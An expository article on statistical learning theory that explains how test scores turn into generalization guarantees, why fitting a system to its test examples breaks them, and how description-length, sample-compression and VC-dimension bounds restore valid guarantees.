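# Trusting a learned system on examples it may have been fitted to: description-length and VC-dimension bounds

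## What a test on fresh examples proves, and how fitting to them breaks the proof

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that relates a system's performance on a sample of examples to its performance on cases outside the sample. The theory treats the system simply as a function from inputs to outputs, whether it is a spam filter, a rule that a doctor applies by hand, or a neural network with billions of parameters. Its main results are generalization bounds, which typically have the form "with probability at least 95%, this system errs on at most 2% of new inputs". The mathematics consists of working out what number can go in place of the 2%.

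The guarantee that a test score supports depends on the score, the number of examples, and whether the examples may have influenced the system's design. If someone finishes the system before collecting the examples, a short calculation turns the score into a guarantee. If the examples may have shaped the system, the same score supports only a weaker guarantee. Two classical ways to measure how much weaker use the number of bits needed to describe the system and the VC dimension, which is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis and measures how freely the available designs can label inputs. Both are corrections to the guarantee for a system that the examples never influenced.

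### Examples, errors and confidence

An *example* is an input together with its correct output, such as an email and the label "spam". When no single output is correct, as with the summary of a document, an example can instead be an input together with a verdict on whether the system's output was acceptable. The examples come from an unknown probability distribution. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates this with papayas. The input is a fruit's colour and softness, the output is whether it tastes good, and the distribution describes the papayas of one island. The *true error* of a rule for judging papayas is the probability that the rule errs on a new papaya from that island. A buyer cares about the true error but can measure only the *observed error*, which is the fraction of the papayas at hand on which the rule errs.

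The theory's only other assumption is *independent draws*: every example comes from the same distribution, and none influences another. The distribution can have any shape, and two papayas that look identical may taste different. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in the theory. It fails easily even in his running example, predicting rain from air pressure and cloud cover, where he concedes that days are only roughly independent, and only when they are far apart.

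Even a randomly drawn sample can be misleading. If 70% of the island's papayas taste good, ten in a row can still all taste bad, with a probability of about six in a million. Every bound therefore allows a small probability, delta (δ), that the sample is so unlucky that the bound is false. The *confidence level* is 1 − δ. The 95% in a 95% bound describes the method, which gives a false bound at most 5% of the time when it is used repeatedly with a new sample each time.

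### From a score to a guarantee

Take a system that is complete before anyone draws the examples. Write ε for its true error and m for the number of examples. On each example the system errs with probability ε, whatever happened on the others, so the number of errors behaves like the number of heads in m flips of a biased coin that lands heads with probability ε. The probability of k heads or fewer is the *binomial tail*:

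Bin(m, k, ε) = Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) · ε^j · (1 − ε)^(m − j)

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the m examples go wrong. With m and k fixed, the tail shrinks as ε grows, because a system with a high true error seldom makes few errors. After seeing k errors, a tester can therefore find the largest true error p between 0 and 1 for which the probability of k or fewer errors is at least δ. Langford calls this number the binomial tail inversion. His *test set bound* is the theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, the true error does not exceed it.

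A count of errors is "too low" if its tail at the real ε is smaller than δ. The counts that are too low run from 0 up to some number k*, and the probability of getting one of them is Bin(m, k*, ε), which is below δ by definition. For any other count, the tail at ε is at least δ, so ε is not discarded and the largest remaining rate is at least ε. The bound is almost tight, since for a system with a large enough true error it fails in exactly a fraction δ of the draws.

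A perfect score makes the calculation easy enough for pencil and paper. The tail for zero errors is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε gives the zero-error form:

true error ≤ ln(1/δ) / m

With 3,000 examples, no errors and δ = 0.05, the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Someone who watches a finished system handle 3,000 independent examples without a mistake can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that it fails on at most one new case in a thousand, but not that it never fails.

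For scores with errors in them there is a convenient approximation. When p lies above the observed error, the tail is at most e raised to the power −2m(p − observed error)², a result that goes back to Chernoff and Hoeffding. Setting this equal to δ again gives the square-root form:

true error ≤ observed error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

The square-root form is convenient, but its bound is much looser than necessary when the error rate is near zero. A coin that almost never lands heads gives very steady counts, and the square-root form doesn't account for that. The table compares it with the exact inversion for 3,000 examples at 95% confidence.

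| Errors in 3,000 | Observed error | Exact bound | Square-root bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 1% | 1.35% | 3.2% |
| 300 | 10% | 10.9% | 12.2% |

For a system that fails a tenth of the time, either column will do. For a system that is supposed to be very reliable, the square-root form gives a much looser bound than the test supports, and its interval can include negative error rates. Langford (2005), in the lecture slides *Practical Generalization Bounds*, computes a 90% confidence interval from 2 errors in 100 examples. The square-root form puts the true error between −10.2% and 14.2%, while the exact calculation has an upper end of 6.2%.

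Doubling the number of error-free examples halves the zero-error bound, but halving the margin in the square-root form takes four times as many examples. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calculates that a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes roughly 15,000 examples, more than the 10,000 in many popular test sets.

Reporting the observed error plus or minus two standard deviations, estimated from the same sample, is common but worse than either form. If the system made no errors, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the interval has no width, so five correct answers would be enough to declare a system perfect. Langford objects to the practice for this reason. The objection matters most for systems with few observed errors, which are the ones people would most like to trust.

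### The learner and the verifier

Langford also presents the bound as a game between two people. A learner wants to convince a sceptical verifier that learning has taken place. The learner chooses a system and hands it over before the verifier draws the examples, counts the errors and computes the bound.

The verifier does not have to trust the learner or know how the system was made. The learner may have trained it on a billion other examples, copied it from a competitor or written it down at random. The bound holds in every case because the proof does not depend on the system's origin. In the lecture *Is Learning Feasible?*, Abu-Mostafa (2012) therefore calls the calculation for a single fixed system "verification" rather than learning. He says it gives no assurance that the score will be good.

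The proof requires the system to be fixed before the examples are drawn. It assumes that the system errs on each example with probability ε, whatever happened on the others. If the learner sees the examples first, the system depends on them, so this assumption no longer holds and the rest of the proof fails. The verifier can still put the same m, k and δ into the formula and get the same 0.1%, and cannot tell from that figure that it is now worthless.

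### Two worthless systems with perfect scores

A lookup table is the crudest way to exploit the wrong order. Suppose the learner gets the 3,000 examples in advance and stores every input with its correct output. The system looks up any input it has stored and flips a coin for the rest. It makes no errors on the 3,000 examples, so the formula gives a true error of at most 0.1%. But if there are two equally common outputs and new inputs almost never repeat old ones, the true error is 50%. As the Dive into Deep Learning chapter points out, this trick is available whenever the inputs are all different, as they usually are with images and other rich data.

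One might reply that no honest designer would build such a thing. The next case needs no dishonesty, and none of its systems ever comes near an example before the test. Take ten inputs whose correct labels are the results of ten fair coin flips, and let 1,024 people guess all ten labels at random. Each guesser has one chance in 1,024 of getting everything right, since 2^10 = 1,024. The probability that at least one of them does so is

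1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,024 ≈ 63%

Abu-Mostafa does nearly the same calculation with a thousand coins, each tossed ten times. Any one coin has about a 0.1% chance of coming up heads every time, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does is about 63%.

Suppose a verifier hears only about the winner and applies the zero-error form of the bound. With ten examples and δ = 0.05, this gives an upper bound of 30% on the winner's true error. But the winner's true error on the next coin flip is 50%, the same as everyone else's.

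The problem is worse with the exact inversion. A guesser who makes one error in ten gets a bound of 39%, which is also false, and the best of 1,024 guessers makes at most one error in over 99.9% of trials. A verifier who tests only the winner, on the same labels used to pick the winner, therefore almost always gets a false guarantee at a stated confidence of 95%. The theorem still holds for any guesser the verifier picks beforehand, who gets a false bound with a probability of about 1.1%, below the 5% that δ allows. The guarantee fails only because the verifier uses the labels to choose which guesser's bound to read.

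### How examples get into a design

*Tailoring* is any influence of the examples on the design of the system. Training is the most obvious form, in which an algorithm adjusts parameters until the system does well on the examples. In tuning, the designer tries several values for a setting, such as the threshold above which a filter discards an email, and keeps the one with the best score. Choosing the best of many finished systems is also tailoring, as the guessers show, even if nobody alters them.

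Redesigning a model after seeing its score is the hardest form of fitting to a test to notice, because the score affects the new model through the researcher's own decisions. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a researcher who tunes a model only on separate data, tests it once and reports a valid confidence interval. The researcher then has a better idea and builds a second model with the same care, but no longer has a fresh test set, because the second model is partly a response to the first one's score. Shared tests encourage this on a large scale. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2021) recounts how, in the early days of common evaluations for speech recognition, researchers who had objected to two tests a year came to test themselves every hour.

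We can check for all of these routes by asking whether a different sample might have led to a different system. If so, the proof for fresh examples no longer applies, whether or not the designer meant to exploit the examples.

Drawing new examples after every change restores the proof, and teams should do it when they can. However, each guarantee that the error rate is at most 0.1% requires 3,000 fresh examples, even if the system never errs. If an expert needs five minutes to judge one output, that is 250 hours of work, and a team that revises its system forty times would need 10,000 hours. Sometimes new examples can't be obtained on demand. A hospital, for instance, cannot order more patients with a rare disease. Examples held back for testing also can't be used for training. Langford notes that for some combinations of problem and learning method, training on the withheld examples would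 have reduced the true error from 50% to zero.

There is also a social reason. People want to compare systems, which is easiest when everyone uses the same benchmark, a public set of examples with a standard way of scoring. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the resulting "iron rule" of machine learning, under which a new method largely has to justify itself by beating the best earlier result on a benchmark. Popular benchmarks stay in use for years. The book edition of *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) says that MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, was the point of reference for comparing algorithms for over a decade. After that long, it is hard to find a designer whose choices were not influenced by earlier scores on the same images.

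Usually we have a system with a good score and reason to suspect that the examples helped to produce the system. The score is still useful evidence. If the 1,024 guessers had to predict 3,000 coin-flip labels instead of ten, the probability that any of them got a perfect score would be at most 1,024 divided by 2^3,000, which is practically zero. Choosing the best guesser after seeing the scores made the ten-label test unreliable, but it barely affects the 3,000-label test. It must therefore be possible to restore a valid guarantee by discounting the score by an amount that depends on how many different systems the examples could have picked out and how many examples there were.

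## Counting possible designs in bits

Specifying one of the 1,024 guessers takes ten bits, the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. More generally, a system's *description length* is the number of bits needed to specify it in a language fixed before drawing the examples. The language can be a programming language, a numbered list of candidates or the format of a settings file, as long as each string of bits specifies at most one system. Few systems have short descriptions, so if a designer found one of them that scored well, few bad systems had the chance to score well by luck.

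### From one bad system to all of them

Choose an error rate ε and call a system bad if its true error is higher than that. Whether a system is bad depends on the distribution and not on the sample, so the list of bad systems stays the same whichever examples come up. A bad system gets each example right with a probability below 1 − ε, and all m of them with a probability of at most

(1 − ε)^m

So far this is the calculation for a fresh test. With ε = 1% and 3,000 examples, the probability is less than one in ten trillion.

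From here on, k is the number of bits in a description, not a number of errors. There are 2^k strings of k bits, so they specify at most 2^k systems, and at most 2^k bad ones. The count can be lower, because some strings may be meaningless and two strings may specify the same system. Including every shorter string brings the total to 2^(k+1) − 1, which adds at most one bit.

The *union bound* adds up the chances. It is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. For two events, Pr(A or B) ≤ Pr(A) + Pr(B), because the sum counts twice the cases in which both happen. The events don't have to be independent. This matters here, since two spam filters that differ in a single word will pass or fail almost every test together. The probability that any bad system in the language gets all m examples right is therefore at most

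2^k · (1 − ε)^m ≤ 2^k · e^(−εm)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and taking logarithms gives k ln 2 − εm = ln δ. Solving for ε gives the description-length bound for a system with no observed errors:

true error ≤ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With k = 0 only one system is possible, and the formula reduces to the one for a fresh test with no errors. Each extra bit adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the numerator, so a designer needs about 69 more examples per bit to keep the bound at 1%.

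If the best of the 1,024 guessers had got every label right on a 3,000-label test, the ten bits would have raised the bound on its error from 0.10% to 0.33%. On the ten-label test, the formula gives a bound of 99%, and solving 2^k · (1 − ε)^m = δ exactly gives 63%. The winner's true error is 50%, so both bounds hold, but they are too loose to be useful.

Take a larger case, a system with a description of 1,000 bits, as much as 125 characters of plain text. It makes no errors on 100,000 examples. At 95% confidence,

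(1,000 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 100,000 ≈ 0.0070

so its true error is at most 0.7%, even if the designer had all 100,000 examples on the desk while writing it. Nearly the whole numerator comes from the description. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9999% would only move the bound from 0.70% to 0.71%.

### Why the designer's method does not matter

The calculation covers every system in the language at once, so with probability at least 1 − δ, no bad system has a perfect score on the sample. When that holds, a system with a perfect score is not bad, whether the designer found it by trying all 2^k systems, running a training algorithm, following a hunch or deliberately looking for a system that would fool the verifier.

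This changes the order of play between learner and verifier. In Langford's account, the learner now commits only to the language. The verifier then draws the examples and gives them to the learner, who studies them and chooses a system. Finally, the verifier computes the bound from the system's description and its errors. The verifier needs no record of the search, because a 1,000-bit description carries the same penalty whether the team rebuilt its system forty times or got it right at the first attempt.

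The bound can be too loose because its proof counts every system the language can express, including those the designer would never have produced on any sample.

### Systems that make some errors

For a system with observed errors, the binomial tail takes the place of (1 − ε)^m. Each of the 2^k systems gets an equal share of the permitted failure probability, δ/2^k, and the union bound adds the shares back up to δ. In practice, the verifier runs the exact test-set calculation with δ/2^k in place of δ. The square-root form changes in the same way:

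true error ≤ observed error + √( (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

For 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the margin is 5.9 percentage points regardless of the observed error. The next table compares this margin with the exact calculation and with the bound for a system that the examples never influenced, all at 95% confidence.

| Errors in 100,000 | Fixed beforehand, exact | 1,000 bits, exact | 1,000 bits, square root |
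|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | 0.7% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.05% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 10.2% | 13.9% | 15.9% |

As with a fresh test, the square-root form is loosest near zero, where it turns a bound of 0.7% into one of 5.9%.

### Descriptions as long as the data

For a system with no observed errors, when m is large, the exact calculation guarantees an accuracy of about 2^(−k/m), which depends only on the ratio of bits to examples. One bit per hundred examples gives a true error of at most 0.7%, one bit per ten examples gives 6.7%, and one bit per two examples gives 29%. At one bit per example the bound reaches 50%. If there are two equally common labels, a coin flip does as well, so the bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but adds nothing to what we knew without any data.

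A list of m yes-or-no labels takes only m bits, whatever the labels are. A table that must also recognise its inputs needs n + 1 bits per example when each input is n bits long. Kearns and Vazirani (1994) give this figure in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, and remark that nobody would expect such a table to have predictive power.

The limit on length was already part of the theorem that gave the bound its name. In *Occam's razor* (1987), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth studied what a computer can learn efficiently. Under a definition Leslie Valiant had proposed three years earlier, an algorithm learns a class of rules, roughly, if it can reach any required error rate and confidence level, for any rule in the class and any distribution of inputs, in computing time that grows only polynomially. The 1987 paper claims that such an algorithm exists whenever a polynomial-time method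 can produce a nearly minimum hypothesis consistent with any sequence of observations. A later philosophical paper, *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, credits the same four authors with the term "Occam algorithm".

"Nearly minimum" makes the theorem usable, because finding the shortest consistent rule is often computationally hard. Kearns and Vazirani give a precise version. An Occam algorithm must output a rule that fits all m examples and whose length is at most

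(n · s)^α · m^β, with α ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ β < 1

where n is the length of an input and s is the length of the shortest description of the true rule. The output may therefore grow with the sample, provided that it grows more slowly than the sample does. With β = ½, for instance, the description grows like √m and the error bound shrinks like 1/√m. As β approaches 1, the number of examples needed grows without limit.

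The 1987 theorem assumes perfect labels. Sakakibara set out to remove this assumption in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples*. Langford's version doesn't need the assumption, since it allows any number of observed errors and lets identical inputs have different outputs.

Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990, showing that for many classes, efficient learning implies the existence of an Occam algorithm. Their result covers classes in which a rule with a short list of exceptions attached is still a rule of the class. If a learned rule is right on most of the sample, the rule and the few examples it gets wrong together give a compressed description of the whole sample. The length of the output in their construction depended on δ. Keinath-Esmail's *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023) proved the converse without that dependence.

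### Unequal weights

Nothing in the union bound requires equal shares. Langford and Blum (2003), in *Microchoice Bounds and Self Bounding Learning Algorithms*, describe δ as a supply that one can divide among the systems as one likes. Give each system c a weight P(c), chosen before seeing the examples, so that all the weights sum to at most one. If the bound for c may fail with probability δ · P(c), the failures still add up to at most δ, and the square-root form becomes

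true error ≤ observed error + √( (ln(1/P(c)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

A weight of 2^(−k) gives the same k ln 2 term as the earlier formula. But the language may now contain infinitely many systems, with descriptions of different lengths, and the bound for each system depends only on the length of its own description.

For this to work, the weights 2^(−length) must sum to at most one. *Kraft's inequality* guarantees this for any *prefix code*, a language in which no complete description is the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where a description ends. For example, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix code, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. To see why the inequality holds, suppose we flip a fair coin repeatedly and write down the results as bits. The flips begin with a given codeword of length k with probability 2^(−k). They can't begin with two different codewords,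 because one would then be the beginning of the other. These events therefore exclude each other, so their probabilities can't sum to more than one.

Ordinary files do not form a prefix code, because a file's contents do not mark where it ends. Langford and Blum mention a crude fix, which gives a description of length k the weight 2^(−2k). This counts every bit twice and raises the 1,000-bit system's bound from 0.7% to 1.4%. Stating the length first adds fewer bits. A standard prefix code for whole numbers uses 19 bits to write 1,000, which raises the bound only from 0.70% to 0.71%.

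Langford calls the weights a "prior", in quotation marks because they don't have to express anyone's beliefs. The bound holds for any weights, but putting almost all the weight on poor systems makes it loose for the good ones. His example is a rule that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If those days are a fresh test, the exact 90% confidence interval for the true error runs from 30% to 47%. If the days were available when the rule was chosen, and the rule had been given a weight of 0.1 beforehand, the interval is four percentage points wider at each end, running from 26% to 51%.

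Langford and Blum show that the expected zero-error bound is smallest when each system's weight equals the probability that the learning algorithm will output it. Nobody knows those probabilities, because they depend on the unknown distribution, but the result suggests choosing a language that gives short descriptions to the systems the algorithm is expected to produce.

### No better formula without more information

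The union bound counts overlapping failures more than once. Langford proves that no formula using only the number of examples, the number of errors, δ and the weights can do noticeably better on every problem, so avoiding this waste requires further information.

Langford's proof constructs a problem in which the failures hardly overlap. A fair coin flip determines the correct label. The input contains one bit for each system in the language, and each system outputs its own bit. Each bit differs from the label with a fixed probability, independently of the other bits. That probability is the system's true error, and he sets it equal to the bound that the system would get with some chosen number of errors. By the definition of the binomial tail inversion, system c then makes that many errors or fewer with probability δ · P(c).

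Because the systems err independently, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − δP(c₁)) · (1 − δP(c₂)) · … ≥ δ − δ²

With δ = 5%, this probability is at least 4.75%, close to the union bound's upper limit of 5%. When this event occurs, any smaller bound on the lucky system's true error would be false. The result also holds for the system with the fewest observed errors, which a designer would normally pick.

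If 1,024 systems of equal weight each copy the label with an error rate of 0.33%, a given system has about a one in 20,000 chance of a perfect score on 3,000 examples. The chance that at least one of the 1,024 gets a perfect score is 4.9%.

Real systems tend to make the same mistakes, and a bound that accounts for this can be much tighter. In the extreme case, which Langford also mentions, all the descriptions specify the same function. The designer then had no real choice, so the ordinary test-set bound is the right one.

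### Recording the choices an algorithm made

A system's natural description can be much longer than necessary. Many learning algorithms build their output in steps, choosing at each step from a short menu. Someone who knows the algorithm can reconstruct the system from the list of choices, such as "second option, fifth option, first option". Langford and Blum's *microchoice bound* uses this list as the description. The algorithm's full supply of δ starts at the first menu and splits equally among the options there, then each share splits equally at the next menu, and so on. If the menus had sizes C₁, C₂, …, C_d, the resulting system has the weight 1/(C₁ · C₂ · … · C_d), and its description length in bits is

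log₂ C₁ + log₂ C₂ + … + log₂ C_d

The data determine which path the algorithm takes, but the tree of all possible paths is fixed before anyone draws an example. Every system therefore has its weight in advance, as the proof requires. Nobody has to write out the whole tree, because the algorithm only needs to record the sizes of the menus it chooses from. This makes it a *self-bounding* algorithm as defined in *Self bounding learning algorithms* (Freund, 2000), which means that it outputs a system along with a reliable upper bound on that system's error.

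Suppose an algorithm looks for a rule of the form "answer yes if feature A or feature B or … is present", with 1,000 features to choose from. At each step it adds the most useful remaining feature or stops. Specifying an arbitrary subset of the features takes 1,000 bits. If the algorithm adds five features and then stops, it has made six choices, each from about 1,000 options, and specifying them takes about 60 bits. If the rule makes no errors on 100,000 examples, counting 60 bits instead of 1,000 lowers the bound on its true error rate from 0.7% to 0.04%.

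The saving depends on the algorithm stopping early. If it adds 500 features, the record takes about 4,800 bits, far more than the 1,000 bits that are enough to specify any subset. The record is longer because it includes the order in which the algorithm added the features, which doesn't affect the finished rule. Langford and Blum accept a looser bound so that the algorithm can compute it while running.

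Langford tested the method on thirteen public data sets. He compared the guarantee from a held-back fifth of the data with a microchoice guarantee that used all the data for training. The microchoice guarantee was sometimes better on the smaller data sets, and it was never vacuous. He presents this as an existence proof that such bounds can be tight enough to use, and adds that most bounds computed from training data have been too loose.

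### Keeping a few examples

Counting bits is awkward when a system contains real numbers, because their decimals may never end and a description in bits could be infinitely long. Some of these systems can be described by a few examples instead. Suppose the true rule labels points positive if they are inside some upright rectangle and negative otherwise. Floyd and Warmuth (1995) describe an algorithm that keeps only the topmost, bottommost, leftmost and rightmost positive examples and draws the smallest upright rectangle around them, so four examples determine the whole system.

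Littlestone and Warmuth (1986) turned this into a bound in *Relating Data Compression and Learnability*. Their *sample compression scheme* consists of two fixed procedures. One selects r examples from the sample, and the other reconstructs from those r examples a system that labels the whole sample correctly.

The proof imagines choosing the positions before the draw, say the examples that will turn up in places 3, 17, 40 and 212. Whatever they turn out to be, they determine a system, and the other m − 4 examples are fresh for that system. If it is bad, it gets all of them right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^(m − 4). In general there are C(m, r) ways to choose r positions, so by the union bound the probability that the scheme produces a bad system is less than

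C(m, r) · (1 − ε)^(m − r)

For a rectangle and 10,000 examples, naming the four positions takes about 49 bits, and at 95% confidence the true error is at most 0.37%. The precision of the coordinates doesn't affect either figure. If the number of positions, r, isn't known beforehand, Langford also divides δ by m, which adds about 13 bits here.

Some systems need a little information besides the examples. Twelve kept points can describe a union of three rectangles, but reconstructing it also requires information about which points belong to the same rectangle. Littlestone and Warmuth let the scheme add a message from a finite set Q, and they multiply the probability by the size of Q. An ordering of the twelve points is enough to group them and takes about 29 bits. If the scheme uses a message and keeps no examples, their theorem becomes the description-length bound.

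Langford found that the bound worked poorly for support vector machines. These classifiers seem ideal for this method because they depend only on some of their training examples, the support vectors, but having too many support vectors could explain the poor result. If half the m examples are support vectors, naming them takes almost m bits and leaves only m/2 examples as a test, so the formula gives a bound of about 75% on the true error.

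Littlestone and Warmuth left open whether every class with a constant VC dimension has a compression scheme of constant size. Moran and Yehudayoff proved in *Proper PAC learning is compressing* that every such class does.

### The language comes first

All these proofs assume that the list of systems is fixed before the examples are drawn. A designer who chooses the description language afterwards can make any description as short as he likes. For example, the earlier lookup table of 3,000 examples takes about three million bits if each input has 1,000 bits, so the bound is vacuous. But suppose the designer sees the examples and then defines a new language in which the single bit 1 means "this table" and a 0 followed by an ordinary description means what that description meant before. The new language is a valid prefix code. With k = 1, the formula puts the true error at no more than 0.12%,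 but it is still 50%.

The count was wrong because it left out the designer's choice of language. If the labels had been different, the designer would have announced a different language, in which the bit 1 stood for a different table. There are 2^3,000 ways to label 3,000 inputs, so specifying the language takes at least 3,000 bits. Including them in the count raises the bound back to 50%.

Milder versions happen without any intent to deceive. A programmer who has seen the data may add a convenient function to a library and then count only the line that calls it. The function's code belongs in the description too. So does a pretrained model that turns short instructions into a working system, if its training included the test examples. A team that wants some freedom in choosing its language can list eight programming languages in advance, then add three bits to the description to identify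 the one it used.

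## VC dimension: counting behaviours when the designs are infinite

A spam filter that discards every email scoring above a threshold t has one setting, but t can be any real number, so the class of such filters is infinite. Most of them have no finite description, so a bound based on description length cannot cover them all. On any given sample, though, most of these filters behave identically. If 3,000 emails all have different scores, which ones a filter discards depends only on where t falls among those scores, and there are 3,001 possible positions. The infinite class can therefore label this sample in only 3,001 ways, and specifying one of them takes fewer than 12 bits.

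In Moscow in the 1960s, Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed a theory based on counting labellings instead of systems. Its basic form covers systems with two possible outputs, positive and negative. For systems with richer outputs, we can count patterns of right and wrong answers.

### Shattering

The *growth function* Π(m) of a class is the largest number of different labellings that its systems produce on any set of m inputs. It is at most 2^m, the number of possible labellings. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its systems produce every possible labelling of that set. The *VC dimension*, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) uses the same definitions.

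Proving that d has a particular value takes two steps. The first is to find one shattered set of that size, which shows that d is at least that value even if the class fails to shatter other sets of the same size. The second is to show that the class shatters no larger set.

When each rule labels a number positive if it lies inside a particular interval, d = 2. Two numbers can be shattered, because an interval can cover both, either one or neither. Three cannot, because no interval covers the outer two and misses the middle one. On m numbers, intervals produce m(m + 1)/2 + 1 labellings, which for ten numbers is 56 out of a possible 1,024. For upright rectangles in the plane, d = 4. No five points can be shattered, because a rectangle that covers the topmost, bottommost, leftmost and rightmost must also cover any that remain.

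A linear threshold rule multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and answers "positive" if the total is at least zero. The class of these rules has VC dimension n + 1. The rules shatter the origin together with the n points that have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, because the constant sets the total at the origin and each weight then sets the total at one other point.

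In the lecture slides *PAC Learning and VC Theory II*, Srebro shows that n + 2 points are too many by treating the constant as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. The points then have n + 1 coordinates, and any n + 2 such points are linearly dependent, so some multipliers, not all zero, make the weighted sum of the points zero. The same multipliers make the weighted sum of the totals zero, whatever the rule. We can assume at least one multiplier is negative, since otherwise we can reverse all the signs. We then label each point positive if its multiplier is positive and negative if its multiplier is negative. If a rule produced this labelling, no term in the weighted sum of the totals would be below zero and at least one would be above it. The sum would then not be zero, so no rule can produce this labelling.

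For linear rules, the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable numbers, but this is not true in general. The rules that answer "positive" when sin(νx) is above zero have only one adjustable number, ν, yet their VC dimension is infinite because they can shatter arbitrarily many of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. For example, ν = (1 + 10 + 1,000)π = 1,011π makes the first and third points negative and the second positive, since the sines of 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π are negative, positive and negative. Apart from the final 1, which is the same for every labelling, each digit of 1,011 sets the label of one point, with 1 for negative and 0 for positive. Further digits can label further points in the same way.

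### From exponential to polynomial growth

Up to m = d, the growth function doubles with every added input. Beyond d, it can't go on doubling, and it slows down far more than one might expect. The *Sauer–Shelah lemma*, which Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published independently in 1972, slightly after Vapnik and Chervonenkis had found it, puts its limit at

Π(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) ≤ (em/d)^d for m ≥ d

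For intervals, the middle expression equals m(m + 1)/2 + 1 exactly, so the lemma cannot be improved in general.

The shortest proof shows something slightly stronger, that any list of different labellings of m inputs shatters at least as many subsets of the inputs as it has labellings. A list with one labelling shatters the empty subset, so the claim holds there. In a longer list, at least two labellings disagree about some input x. We can split the list into the labellings that make x positive and those that make it negative, and by induction the claim holds for both shorter lists. Neither shorter list shatters a subset containing x, because each gives x only one label. If only one of them shatters a subset A, the full list shatters A too. If both do, the full list shatters both A and A together with x. The full list therefore shatters at least as many subsets as the two shorter lists do,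 counting a subset twice if both shatter it, which proves the claim. When the VC dimension is d, every shattered subset has at most d members, so the number of labellings is at most the number of subsets of that size or smaller, which is the middle expression in the lemma.

In the blog post *Why Think, When You Can Do the Experiment?* (2011), the statistician Cosma Shalizi uses this lemma to explain the word "dimension". The exponent d controls how fast the number of distinguishable systems grows with the sample size, much as ordinary dimension controls how fast a body's volume grows with its length. Linear rules on 100 input variables have d = 101, so by the lemma they can label 200,000 examples in at most about 2^1,252 of the 2^200,000 possible ways.

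### The second sample

Π(m) can't simply replace 2^k in the description-length bound. The union bound requires a list fixed before anyone draws the examples, and the list of labellings depends on which inputs are drawn. A labelling of the sample also doesn't determine a system's true error, since two filters can agree on all 3,000 emails and differ on the next one.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved both problems by comparing the sample with a second sample of the same size, often called a ghost sample because it exists only in the proof. MLweb's *Symmetrization (where we start seeing ghost samples)* works through this step in detail. Suppose that some system's true error exceeds its observed error by at least ε, and take the system with the largest excess. The choice depends only on the first sample, so the second sample is a fresh test for that system. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits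 how often an average strays from its expected value, the error on the second sample is within ε/2 of the true error with a probability of at least one half, provided that mε² is at least 2. When that happens, the system's error on the second sample exceeds its error on the first by at least ε/2. Therefore

Pr(some true error exceeds its observed error by ε) ≤ 2 · Pr(some second-sample error exceeds its first-sample error by ε/2)

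The true error no longer appears on the right-hand side. That side depends on a system only through its labels for the 2m inputs, so there are at most Π(2m) cases to consider.

We now pair each example in the first sample with one in the second, and flip a fair coin for each pair to decide whether the two swap places. The swaps don't change any probabilities, because all 2m examples are independent draws from the same distribution. Once the 2m examples are drawn, the list of labellings is fixed and only the coin flips are random. For any one labelling on the list, a pair with two right answers or two wrong ones contributes 0 to the comparison, and every other pair contributes +1 or −1 depending on its coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over all m pairs reaches ε/2 with probability at most e^(−mε²/8).

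The union bound over the labellings then gives a total probability of at most 2 · Π(2m) · e^(−mε²/8). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε yields the bound in MLweb's *My first VC bound*:

true error ≤ observed error + √( 8 · (ln Π(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

The Sauer–Shelah lemma allows ln Π(2m) to be replaced with d · ln(2em/d) when 2m is at least d. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every system in the class at once, so the verifier again needs no record of how the designer searched.

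A system with no observed errors gets a better bound from the same coins. If it makes no errors on the first sample and at least εm/2 on the second, every one of those errors must have ended up in the second sample, and the coins produce that result with a probability of at most 2^(−εm/2). The rest of the argument is the same, and it leads to

true error ≤ 2 · (log₂ Π(2m) + log₂(2/δ)) / m

For linear rules with 100 inputs and 100,000 training examples, this gives an error bound of 2.5% at 95% confidence. The square-root form gives a margin of 26.4 percentage points.

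### The examples a learner cannot do without

A long description only shows that one particular proof fails, but a large VC dimension means that on some distributions every learning method needs many examples.

Suppose a class shatters d inputs, the distribution picks uniformly among them, and a fair coin flip decides the correct label of each. However the coins land, some system in the class gets all d labels right. A learner that sees fewer than d/2 examples has no information about the labels of more than half the inputs, and it gets half of those wrong on average. Its expected error, averaged over all labellings, is therefore at least 1/4, so its expected error on at least one labelling is also at least 1/4. Srebro deduces that the error on that labelling is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

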